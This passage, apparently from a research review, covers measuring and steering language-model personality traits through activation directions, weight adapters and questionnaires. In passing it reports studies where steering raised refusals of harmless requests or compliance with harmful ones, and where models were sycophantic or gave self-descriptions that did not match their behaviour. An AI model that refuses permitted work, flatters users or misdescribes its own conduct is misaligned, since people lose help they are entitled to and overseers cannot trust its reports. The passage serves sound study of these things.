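Trait directions often overlap, so a change in one trait also changes the model's measured position on another. Suppose the directions for agreeableness and openness have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If a model's activations move by 2 units along the agreeableness direction, the openness projection rises by 2 × 0.5 = 1, even if the model has become no more open. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found correlated directions for the Big Five, with agreeableness and openness among the related pairs. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) extracted eight directions for styles of reasoning and found that they amounted to only about two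 to four independent ones, depending on the model.

Researchers can make the trait axes perpendicular by removing their overlap, but that overlap may reflect a real relationship between the traits. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* found that directions altered this way had much less influence on the model's behaviour. For measurement, it is safer to keep the original directions and report how similar they are, so that readers don't count the same difference twice.

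Straight axes may be an approximation. *PersonaManifold* (2026) estimated that persona activations in three models lie on a curved surface with 15 to 23 dimensions. The straight-line distance between two personas can therefore understate how far apart they are along the surface. A direction that corresponds to more warmth in a teacher persona might correspond to something else in a ghost persona. Lu and colleagues likewise doubt that a single straight direction captures everything about the assistant, and note that some of its character may be in the weights without appearing in the activations.

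### Who can take the readings

All these methods require access to a model's activations, so outsiders can apply them only to models with public weights, unless a company grants them access to a closed model. Companies can take the same readings from their own closed models, but outsiders without access would have to rely on the companies' reports. Lu and colleagues tested none of the most capable models of the time, and none that reasoned before answering.

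Researchers with access to a model's activations can measure its traits with fairly little computation. Ma and colleagues needed about two hours on a single graphics processor to measure five traits in one of their small models. Once researchers have a direction for a trait, projecting each new response onto it takes very little extra computation and no judge. This makes activations well suited to tracking one model from turn to turn or from one version to the next, where the network and the axis stay much the same. For choosing between models from different developers, what the models do and write, other than their questionnaire answers, is still more direct evidence.

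## Shifting a model along trait axes and combining the shifts

A correlation between a trait score and a behaviour does not show what would happen if the trait changed. Planful agents succeed more often, for example, but perhaps only because they tend to be newer models. An intervention changes only the trait and keeps the model and prompts the same, so any difference in behaviour beyond chance comes from that change. It also shows whether a developer can use the axes to move a model to a chosen position.

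### Three checks

Researchers can apply a change at different strengths, or doses, and compare the scores with those of the unmodified model. If traits work as coordinates, the results should pass three checks:

- **Dose:** the target trait rises steadily as the dose increases, and falls when the dose is negative.
- **Side effects:** the other traits stay where they were.
- **Additivity:** two changes together shift each trait by the sum of their separate shifts.

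To see how the additivity check works, suppose that a model scores 2.0 for conscientiousness on a scale from −4 to +4. With change A alone it scores −1.0, with change B alone 2.2, and with both −1.2. A's shift is −3.0 and B's is +0.2, so together they should shift the score by −2.8, to −0.8. The measured score is 0.4 lower than that. This leftover is the interaction:

interaction = both − A alone − B alone + baseline = −1.2 + 1.0 − 2.2 + 2.0 = −0.4

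The formula combines four measured scores, so its standard error is √4 = 2 times that of one score. If each score has a standard error of 0.2, the interaction has a standard error of 0.4, and this result could easily be due to chance.

The ends of the scale can also produce an apparent interaction. If A and B each lower a score from 2 to −2, the predicted score after applying both is −6, but the lowest possible score is −4. The apparent interaction would therefore be at least +2.

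Side effects do not rule out precise control if they are regular. Suppose that adapter 1 raises agreeableness by 2 and openness by 0.4, while adapter 2 raises them by 0.5 and 1.6. A developer who wants to raise agreeableness by 1 and leave openness alone needs doses d₁ and d₂ that satisfy

2 × d₁ + 0.5 × d₂ = 1

0.4 × d₁ + 1.6 × d₂ = 0

The solution is d₁ = 0.533 and d₂ = −0.133. Agreeableness rises by 1.067 − 0.067 = 1, and the two shifts in openness, +0.213 and −0.213, cancel out.

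This calculation assumes that effects are proportional to the dose, that a negative dose does the opposite of a positive one, and that shifts add together. It also becomes impractical when two adapters do nearly the same thing. If adapter 2 raised the traits by 1.8 and 0.5, the doses would have to be 1.79 and −1.43, which is nearly five times as much total change for the same result.

### Training ten adapters

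*Persona Cartography* carries out all three checks. An adapter leaves a model's original weights alone and stores a change to add to them:

new weights = W + s × ΔW

An adapter changes a table of original weights, W, to W + sΔW, where ΔW is the trained change and s is the dose, which the researchers call the scale. A scale of 1 applies the adapter as trained, 0 switches it off and −1 reverses it. Two adapters are combined by adding both changes to W. Each ΔW is the product of two much smaller tables, so a change to a 4,096 × 4,096 table can be stored as about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

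The researchers trained an amplifier and a suppressor for each of the Big Five traits, in three steps:

1. They wrote a short constitution for each adapter, a description in the first person. It told the model to resemble one end of the trait, not to resemble the other end, and not to vary on the remaining four traits.
2. Another model, GLM-4.5-Air, wrote a pair of replies to each prompt, one for each end of the trait. Training then made the desired reply more likely and the other one less likely.
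3. The model wrote reflections about itself and conversations with itself in character, and the researchers trained it further on these texts.

The method that the researchers adapted takes the rejected reply from the model being trained. They found that using GLM for both replies gave cleaner adapters with fewer correlations between traits. This makes sense because replies by GLM and Llama differ in many ways besides the trait, and training on such a pair would teach the model all those differences.

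The experiments used six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, two Qwen3 models and three Gemma 3 models. Only Llama went through the full set of tests, including judged replies. The main evidence for the others comes from the TRAIT scenario test and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

On Llama, each of the ten adapters shifted its own trait in the intended direction, and by more than it shifted any other trait. This mostly shows that the training worked. Applying the adapters at other doses, in reverse or in mixtures is a more demanding test, because the researchers never trained the model to behave in a particular way under those conditions.

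### Other doses, reversals and mixtures

In all six models, the target trait changed mostly steadily with the scale. Reversing an amplifier or suppressor also reversed its effect on the trait. *Personality Vector* (2025) had already reported continuous control of traits, and combinations of several traits, by merging weight changes, so this result does not depend on one training method.

To test additivity, the researchers combined Llama's conscientiousness suppressor with its extraversion amplifier. The conscientiousness score was close to the score with the suppressor alone, and the extraversion score was close to the score with the amplifier alone. They also combined the openness and neuroticism amplifiers at a range of scales and could adjust the two traits fairly independently.

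Neither adapter in the first mixture was meant to change openness, agreeableness or neuroticism. On these traits, the mixture behaved fairly similarly to the single adapters, but the researchers found its effects harder to predict. This may limit how well a developer could cancel side effects by choosing doses, since the calculation assumes that both the intended effects and the side effects add up.

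Larger shifts also reduce the model's accuracy. The researchers combined five adapters at random scales, one for each trait, and tested Llama on MMLU. They expect little loss of accuracy up to a total scale of about 2. Above that, a loss is much more likely, although it depends on the adapters. With five traits, a total of 2 allows an average scale of only 0.4 per trait. Larger models lost less accuracy, so they may tolerate stronger combinations.

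Adapters trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 instead of GLM behaved much the same. The trait shifts also stayed strong when the researchers reduced each ΔW to the product of one column and one row. Adapters trained on the finished assistant still worked when applied to a model with blended weights, only a quarter of the way from the pre-trained model to the assistant.

The adapters' effect also lasted through a conversation. A system prompt calling for low openness lowered Llama's openness score at first, but the score drifted back to its usual level over 15 turns. With an openness adapter, the score stayed low throughout.

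### Frustration and refusals

Some of the tests measured behaviour that matters for safety. Gemma 3 27B becomes increasingly frustrated when it cannot solve a puzzle, and its messages can turn into pleas for help. When the researchers gave it impossible puzzles over eight turns, the neuroticism amplifier increased the frustration and the suppressor reduced it. Reversing either adapter had roughly the effect of the other. Frustration is close in meaning to neuroticism, so this is a modest test of how far a trait shift carries over to other behaviour.

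Refusals are further from the definition of agreeableness. Lowering Llama's agreeableness made it comply with more harmful requests, though someone might expect a less agreeable model to refuse more. The constitution's definition of agreeableness included altruism as well as trust and compliance, and lower altruism may have had a larger effect than lower trust and compliance. A developer who relied on the everyday meaning of "agreeableness" could have shifted the model in the wrong direction.

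Raising agreeableness made Llama comply with fewer harmful requests but also refuse more harmless ones. Raising conscientiousness had little effect on either. Combining the two shifts and adjusting their scales reduced harmful compliance with only a small increase in refusals of harmless requests.

This result is useful, but additivity would not predict it at the original doses. If conscientiousness barely affects refusals, adding it should leave the agreeableness amplifier's needless refusals in place. Either the change of scale caused the improvement, or the two adapters interacted helpfully. A developer could benefit from such an interaction, but would have to find it by trial and error because it can't be predicted from the separate effects.

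### What all the adapters have in common

The researchers also trained a control adapter, using a constitution that instructed the model not to vary on any of the five traits. It should have changed nothing, but it affected Gemma's frustration and how often Llama apologised after a user wrongly told it that it had made a mistake. Its effect on these apologies was almost as large as the agreeableness amplifier's. Anyone who compared that amplifier only with the unmodified model would therefore have attributed to agreeableness an effect that may come mostly from the training procedure.

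A simple model shows what such a common effect does. Suppose that every adapter adds p to a score because of the training procedure, and that the trait itself adds t for an amplifier and −t for a suppressor. Then

amplifier's shift = p + t

suppressor's shift = p − t

An amplifier shifts the model by p + t and a suppressor shifts it by p − t, where t is the trait effect and p is the part the two shifts share. Half the difference between the shifts is therefore t, and half their sum is p. Reversing the amplifier gives −p − t, which differs from the suppressor's shift by 2p. Five adapters at full scale add 5p, so a mixture can change the model considerably even when its trait effects cancel out.

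The adapters for initiative, one of the four factors that *Persona Cartography* derived from conversations, show this problem. The amplifier raised initiative and the suppressor lowered it less strongly, but both reduced epistemic caution. If the drop in caution came from the change in initiative, the two adapters should have moved caution in opposite directions.

An unpublished project on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, has found part of the common effect in the weights. Its working notes, *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026), describe 134 adapters, one per personality adjective, trained with a version of the same method. In the adapters from the final stage of training, on the model's own reflections and conversations, 15% of the squared length lies along one shared direction. Adding only this direction to the original model turned advice into first-person narration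 such as "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now" and raised the share of in-character answers from 0 to 46%. The control adapter in *Persona Cartography* may have changed behaviour partly for this reason, since it went through the same kind of training.

The similarity between adapters' weights also depends on the stage of training. After the first stage, which used pairs of contrasting replies, adapters for opposite ends of a trait had an average cosine similarity of −0.08. For adapters from the final stage, the average was +0.12. Training on pairs pushes opposite adapters apart, while training on a model's own writing teaches every model the same habit of talking about itself. Adapters for opposite traits can therefore point in similar directions.

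The project also trained ten Big Five adapters, using only the first stage, on constitutions adapted from those in *Persona Cartography*. *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)* reports how an LLM judge scored the adapters on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives each shift as a percentage of the room left on the scale in that direction. The project uses emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and intellect (which is close to openness).

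| Adapter | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Intellect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion up | **+64** | +39 | −35 | −12 | −28 |
| Extraversion down | **−21** | −4 | −9 | +27 | −6 |
| Agreeableness up | +7 | **+60** | −26 | +19 | −27 |
| Agreeableness down | −11 | **−36** | −10 | +1 | −10 |
| Conscientiousness up | −4 | −5 | **+35** | +8 | −8 |
| Conscientiousness down | −20 | −7 | **−48** | −33 | −27 |
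| Emotional stability up | −7 | −8 | −6 | **+10** | −15 |
| Emotional stability down | −12 | 0 | −22 | **−26** | −16 |
| Intellect up | −7 | −6 | −35 | −13 | **+68** |
| Intellect down | −4 | −16 | −13 | −5 | **−23** |

All ten adapters moved their own trait in the intended direction, and eight moved it more than any other trait. The percentages make some shifts look larger than they are. For example, the original model already scored 5.59 for conscientiousness, so +35% means a rise of only about half a point.

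All eight adapters for other traits lowered conscientiousness, whether they amplified or suppressed their own trait, and intellect shows the same pattern. The extraversion amplifier changed conscientiousness by −35 and the suppressor changed it by −9. By the formulas above, the two adapters share an effect of −22, and the direction of the trait shift accounts for another 13 points, which lower the score for the amplifier and raise it for the suppressor. The shared effect could come from the training procedure. It could also arise because the original model scored high on both conscientiousness and intellect, so almost any disturbance might make it look less careful and less clever to a judge. Each score is based on only 24 prompts, so the small entries in the table are unreliable.

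### Mixtures that do not add up

The same project tested additivity across all five traits at once in *Additivity of the Big Five steering axes*. The researchers built an axis for each trait by averaging the adapters for adjectives at its high end and subtracting the average for those at its low end. They added each of ten mixtures of these axes to the model's weights at two positive and two negative doses. The largest dose was about the size of one adapter, according to *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both*. An LLM judge scored the model's answers, and the researchers compared each mixture's shifts with the sum of the shifts from its separate axes.

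The median leftover was 53% of the predicted effect. Taking the five traits together, it was typically 0.78 points, about 2.5 times the judge's measurement noise of 0.32. The project had decided in advance that additivity would hold only if the leftover was within the noise, so it recorded a failure.

The evidence is probably weaker than these figures suggest. The noise of 0.32 appears to be the error in one set of scores, but the leftover combines several. Combining four equally noisy sets, as in the conscientiousness example, would double the error to about 0.63, which is not far below 0.78.

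The researchers also rescaled each mixture to the same size as a single axis, which means adding two axes at right angles at 1 ÷ √2 = 0.71 of their usual strength. A perfectly additive model would then produce 71% of the full sum. The formula in the notes predicts the full sum, so if the researchers did not scale the prediction down too, even a perfectly additive model would show a leftover of 29%.

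Some of the results would still be hard to explain. The table gives the leftover for several mixtures at the largest doses, as a percentage of the predicted effect. A negative dose reverses the whole mixture.

| Mixture | Dose −2 | Dose +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness + emotional stability | 15% | 53% |
| Extraversion + conscientiousness | 37% | 39% |
| Agreeableness + conscientiousness | 40% | 58% |
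| Agreeableness − intellect | 71% | 47% |
| Extraversion − conscientiousness | 146% | 121% |

At the positive dose, the last mixture is more extraverted and less conscientious, the same combination whose effects roughly added up in *Persona Cartography*. The studies used different models, ways of building the axes and measures of success. *Persona Cartography* compared each target trait's score in the mixture with its score under the matching adapter alone, and described the effects on the other three traits only as harder to predict. The Qwen project combined the errors on all five traits. Both results could therefore be right if intended effects add up better than side effects.

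Only one of the two mixtures that push the model's traits in opposite directions did unusually badly. The agreeableness and conscientiousness mixture, which raises both traits, had a leftover of 184% at a smaller dose. Both results count against the project's first interpretation, that the pattern depended on whether a mixture pushes the traits in the same direction or in opposite directions.

Uneven responses to single axes may explain some of the failures. In a related experiment, the researchers shifted the model along five axes they had derived by factor analysis of the adapters. On the competence axis, a dose of −2 lowered the judged trait by 3.5 points, while a dose of +2 raised it by 0.7. The original model was already near the top of that scale, so a second change had little room to raise it further.

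The shifts from prompts and adapters were not additive either. The researchers measured shifts in the model's activations relative to the shift from a trait prompt alone, which they set to 1.00. The matching adapter alone produced a shift of 0.70, and the two together produced 1.18, less than the sum of the separate shifts, 1.70. A developer who measures an adapter's effect without a system prompt may therefore overestimate how much it adds to a product that already uses a system prompt.

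The map of weights can still be informative even if adding two shifts doesn't produce the personality their coordinates predict. The researchers tried 72 evenly spread directions and found that directions further apart tended to produce personalities that differed more, with a correlation of 0.65. So neighbouring points usually give similar personalities.

### Adding trait directions to activations

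Researchers can also shift a trait without changing the weights. They extract a trait direction v from the model's activations and add it back at one layer while the model writes:

new activation = activation + dose × v

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extracted ten directions from Qwen 2.5-7B, one for each end of each Big Five trait. An LLM judge then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly the answers showed each quality. The table shows six of the ten.

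| Direction | Dose −1 | No change | Dose +1 | Dose +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Judges from two other companies gave almost the same scores. The unmodified model is already close to the maximum for "dependable" and "calm", so adding those directions changes almost nothing. "Self-interested" barely rises even at a dose of 2, which the researchers attribute to safety training. A dose of 1 therefore changes different traits by different amounts. The layer also matters. The careless direction gave a score of 84 at layer 20, but only 16 at layer 15 and 18 at layer 25.

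Feng and colleagues describe the effects as linear because doses and questionnaire scores correlate at more than 0.9 for most traits. With only a few doses, such a correlation is weak evidence that the relationship is linear. In the table, scores for "careless" correlate with the dose at 0.93, yet successive increases in dose raise them by 2, 81 and 12 points.

They also tested combinations of directions. Adding the outgoing and compassionate directions raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate direction from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. These tests checked only whether each score rose or fell as expected. Additivity is a stricter condition because the size of the shift must also match.

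Feng and colleagues also report that steering preserves general knowledge, with Qwen scoring 0.70 on MMLU compared with 0.71 before steering. But they used a version of the method that sets doses automatically for each question, and the doses on this test were near zero. The result shows that the method can leave a model nearly unchanged when personality is irrelevant, but not how a strong trait shift would affect the model's abilities.

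Their directions are only approximately at right angles, and "nervous" overlaps with "careless". *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) reports less independence, with the Big Five directions in two models of about 8 billion parameters depending substantially on one another.

### Retraining each direction after the last

In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) start from the problem that shifts along different traits interfere with each other. They train a linear probe for each trait and add its direction at the layer where it best separates high and low examples. When they shift several traits, they add the directions at different layers. A shift at an early layer changes all the later activations, so the direction of a later probe trained on unshifted activations may no longer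 point towards its trait.

Their solution is to train the probes one after another. They train the second on a mixture of normal activations and activations shifted by random amounts along the first probe's direction. The third probe's training data includes shifts along the first two directions, and so on. Each probe's direction therefore has to work whether or not the earlier shifts are present.

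They tested this on Llama 3 8B by trying to raise extraversion and neuroticism while lowering agreeableness. The model wrote short answers to questionnaire statements, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. A large increase in perplexity, which here measures how unpredictable the text is, suggests that the text is becoming incoherent.

| Method | Perplexity | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
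|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Probes trained separately | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| Probes trained in sequence | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |
| Trained in sequence, random layers | 14.79 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 |

Training in sequence gave much larger shifts with less damage, although perplexity still rose by 46%. The choice of layers mattered just as much, because the traits hardly moved when the layers were random. The researchers expect a limit on the number of traits, since each added trait lowers the dose the others can have before the text breaks down.

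This solves a practical problem, but it weakens the idea of a fixed axis. The neuroticism direction now depends on which traits came before it, so training the probes in another order could produce a different direction with the same name. Hoppe and colleagues compared their combined result with a target profile, not with the sum of the separate shifts. They found a good way to reach a chosen position, but a developer could not work out how strongly to apply each shift from single-trait measurements.

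### From personality tests to social tasks

In most of these experiments, researchers judged a shift by the trait they set out to change. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, also looked at the effects of shifts on broader social tasks. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. Each feature has a direction that researchers can add to the activations.

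To find one feature for each Big Five trait in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to everyday situations, one high and one low. The conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of the high reactions and only 31 of the low ones. After they reworded all the texts, the numbers were 349 and 20, so the feature doesn't depend on particular words. The openness feature was less selective, at 234 and 102 before rewording and 208 and 113 afterwards.

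They then changed the strength of each feature and observed the effect in two settings. In the TRAIT scenarios, the model explained its reasoning and chose an option, and the researchers counted incoherent answers separately. Changing the features shifted the model's choices in both directions while its answers remained coherent. On SocialEval, a test of social intelligence, the same changes improved some interpersonal abilities and worsened others, depending on the trait.

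The social tasks were not used to find or choose the features, so these changes are better evidence that the shifts affect general behaviour than higher scores on the original trait would be. Zhang and colleagues note that the gains and losses resemble those associated with the same traits in people. But a model could have learned that pattern from descriptions of people. It could then still behave differently from a person with the same trait in situations that such descriptions rarely cover. The selection rule was also lenient, since a feature qualified if it produced a clear and coherent change on just one trial question.

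## Checking trait scores against what models do

A model can get the same trait scores every time and still behave quite differently from what those scores suggest. Psychologists look for three kinds of evidence that a score measures the intended trait:

- **Convergent validity:** different measures of the same trait agree. A questionnaire score for verbosity should correlate with ratings of how verbose the model's answers are.
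- **Discriminant validity:** measures of different traits agree less. The verbosity score should correlate less with ratings of caution than with ratings of verbosity.
- **Predictive validity:** the score predicts behaviour that nobody used to calculate it.

High reliability is not evidence of validity. A model that picks 4 for every statement gets identical scores on every repetition, whatever trait the scale is meant to measure. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* reports that a model's profile changes with the choice of items, so a researcher could produce a particular profile by selecting items. Serapio-García and colleagues checked convergent and discriminant validity by comparing two Big Five questionnaires, but both were self-reports.

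### A questionnaire and 2,500 answers

Contreras tested whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour, measuring habits of AI assistants instead of human traits. His 300 items consisted of 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and 60 scenarios with four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

He kept 100 of the statements, which formed five factors:

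- responsiveness: adapts to the user and engages with the request
- deference: stays within the request and withholds its own judgment
- guardedness: is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests
- boldness: is original, confident and opinionated
- verbosity: adds disclaimers, introductions and offers to continue

This is a very good questionnaire by the usual standards. The first 15 runs and the last 15 gave the same factors, with a congruence of at least 0.957, and the models' scores in the two halves correlated at 0.965 or more. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every scale. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, at least 90 of the 100 statements stayed with their factor. Verbosity was the least stable factor, with a congruence of only 0.61 without OpenAI's four models.

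To observe behaviour, he wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each factor, that invited the relevant behaviour without requiring it. For example, a request for restaurant recommendations gives a bold model the chance to be opinionated. Each model answered every request five times, giving 2,500 answers. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them, producing 906 ratings. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as LLM judges, and each scored every answer except those by models from its own developer. People and judges used the same five statements, such as "The AI provided more information than what was asked for".

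The table shows how the three sources correlated across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
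| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

People and judges agreed fairly well, so the models differ in ways that observers can see. The questionnaire scores miss most of these differences. Their average correlation with people's ratings is 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

Even two forms of self-report disagreed. Contreras found an average correlation of −0.07 between the models' ratings of statements and their choices in scenarios about the same habits.

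### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them, so a low correlation could simply be due to noisy ratings. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

The square root is the ceiling, the correlation one would expect to observe if the two underlying quantities were perfectly correlated.

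For verbosity, the self-report scores had a reliability of 0.994 and people's ratings had a reliability of 0.31, so the ceiling on their correlation is √(0.994 × 0.31) = 0.56. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.40 by this ceiling gives a corrected correlation of 0.71. For guardedness, the ceiling is √(0.975 × 0.62) = 0.78, and the correction only changes the correlation from −0.14 to −0.18. Noise in the ratings may hide a strong link for verbosity, but it can't explain the weak negative correlation for guardedness.

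The correction makes the estimate larger but no more certain. The 95% interval for the observed verbosity correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25, which includes negative correlations and impossible values above 1. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising the reliability from 0.31 to 0.80 would take about nine times as many ratings, or about 330 per model instead of the median of 37.

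The formula also corrects only for the kinds of error that the reliability figures include. The figure of 0.994 comes from repeating the same statements, so it leaves out the effect of switching from statements to scenarios, which changed the models' order completely.

### Verbosity and guardedness

Contreras notes that people's self-descriptions best match others' impressions on traits that are easy to see and carry little praise or blame. Verbosity is such a trait. Self-reported verbosity seems to track unrequested additions more than length, since it correlated at 0.35 with the number of offers to continue but at only 0.12 with the number of words. When he analysed each request separately, verbosity was the only factor with a reliably positive link between self-reports and behaviour, averaging 0.22.

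Models' descriptions of their own guardedness did not resemble people's ratings, even though this trait should have been at least as easy to confirm. Its human ratings were the most reliable, and the judges agreed with them best. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.92 SD above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as almost 2 SD less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average.

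Contreras suggests that training may lead models to describe themselves as careful regardless of how they behave. This doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.6, which described itself as unusually unguarded. The scale and the ratings may also cover different things. Only six of the 16 guardedness statements are about refusals or possible misuse, and several of the others are about being neutral or impersonal. The raters judged whether the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked".

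On the four requests meant to bring out caution, self-reported guardedness correlated with people's ratings at 0.35. That is more encouraging, but it is based on only six to nine ratings per model, and the interval includes zero. For responsiveness, the correlation fell from 0.18 to −0.42 on the four requests meant to bring out that trait. An earlier version of the study reported a positive correlation for guardedness over all the requests, but it disappeared when Contreras corrected a scoring mistake.

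A further problem is that the scoring key reverses all 29 responsiveness statements, so a model can only get a high score by disagreeing with them. Some of these statements contradict one another. For example, one describes treating the user's instructions as a starting point and another describes following them exactly, but a model that agrees with both looks unresponsive. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest responsiveness score, 1.49, which means its average answer to these statements was 4.51 before reversal. It also had the highest verbosity score.

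The scoring key also reverses every deference statement but none of the boldness or guardedness statements. If some models agree with most statements and others don't, responsiveness should correlate negatively with boldness, and deference negatively with guardedness. Both did, at −0.63 and −0.64. The five factors may therefore partly reflect the agreement bias found in other questionnaires, even though this one covers assistant habits instead of human traits. Contreras acknowledges that this bias may have made the scales look more consistent.

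### What judges and self-report have in common

On responsiveness, self-report scores correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.59 with human ratings, so if one trait explained all three measures, the correlation between self-report and human ratings should be at least 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31. The questionnaire and the judges' ratings may therefore both reflect something that human ratings don't.

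The evidence for this is only suggestive. With 25 models, the shortfall from 0.31 could be due to chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but would not be after correcting for the five factors tested.

The correlation between self-report and judges' verdicts rose to 0.67 after Contreras controlled for word count, formatting and exclamation marks, so these don't explain the link. He suspects that training gives models a common idea of how a helpful assistant sounds, which affects both their self-descriptions and their verdicts. Capability could also explain the link, because weaker models may agree with more statements, which lowers their responsiveness scores, and judges may also rate their answers lower.

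Either way, a researcher who checked this questionnaire only against LLM judges would have concluded that its responsiveness scale worked well. More judges would not have revealed the problem if they shared the same bias. Validating a questionnaire therefore requires calibration against people, as does scoring open answers.

### Card games, stereotypes and moral dilemmas

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaire scores with tasks that psychologists use to study people. They tested 12 models trained to follow instructions. Six were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and six were large, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The models answered a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, and then did four tasks:

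- **Risk-taking:** the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones cost points.
- **Social bias:** the model matches words for social groups, such as typically White and Black names, with good and bad attributes.
- **Honesty:** the model answers factual questions and says how confident it is, then rates its confidence again on review. One score measures whether confidence matches accuracy, and another whether the two ratings agree.
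- **Sycophancy:** the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. The score shows how often it changes its answer to match.

The researchers used studies of people to set the expected direction of the link between each trait and each task. For example, more extraverted people take more risks. About 24% of the links between traits and behaviour in the models were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only Qwen3 235B matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82%. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but with wide margins of error.

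A trait can work as a coordinate even if it relates to behaviour differently in models than in people. A high agreeableness score could go with less sycophancy and still be useful, as long as the link were the same in every model. But if the direction of the link differs from model to model, one set of loadings can't describe them all.

The figures for individual models come from variation between system prompts, temperatures and repeated runs, so they show whether GPT-4o is more sycophantic when it describes itself as more agreeable. They don't show whether models with higher agreeableness scores are more sycophantic than other models, which is what someone comparing GPT-4o with Claude needs to know.

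The persona experiment is more convincing because it changed the self-reports a lot. Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt, then used logistic regression to test how well different scores predicted which answers came from the persona. The coefficients were about 3.6 to 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness and −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy. A self-regulation persona also changed the models' self-reports but had no reliable effect on how many cards they turned over.

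A prompt can change how a model describes itself while barely affecting the behaviour that people would associate with that description. Training can affect behaviour more. In *Persona Cartography*, for example, the agreeableness adapters changed how often Llama refused requests.

### More specific questions

Broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked about the behaviour itself. They asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it was cautious. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

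The researchers gave 11 models the same four kinds of task, either in the same conversation as the self-report questions or in a separate one. They also measured how consistently each model behaved in the two settings. The first two columns of the table show correlations between self-report and behaviour, averaged over models.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour |
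|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Under the same conditions, no Big Five trait had an average correlation above 0.07 in the expected direction with any of these behaviours. Specific questions correlated much more strongly with behaviour, but partly because they influenced the model. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it. For sycophancy, the correlation between answers and behaviour disappeared when the questions were asked in a separate conversation.

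Sycophancy also shows that self-report can't be blamed for every failed prediction. A model's sycophancy in one setting did not predict its sycophancy in the other, so no questionnaire could have predicted both. Social bias, by contrast, hardly changed, and models tended to give more stereotyped answers in the conditions where they most strongly said they intended to avoid stereotypes. This negative link could still be useful for prediction, but anyone who took the stated intentions literally would draw the wrong conclusion.

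Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall link between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. Personas made self-reports more consistent but did not restore the link in any of the other nine models. These correlations again describe variation within each model, so they don't show whether specific questions would rank different models correctly.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models with one another. They rewrote 155 questionnaire statements as descriptions of how a model gives advice, and turned each into about 15 scenarios in which a user asks what to do. Three people checked that every scenario fitted its statement. Each model rated the statements and gave advice in the scenarios.

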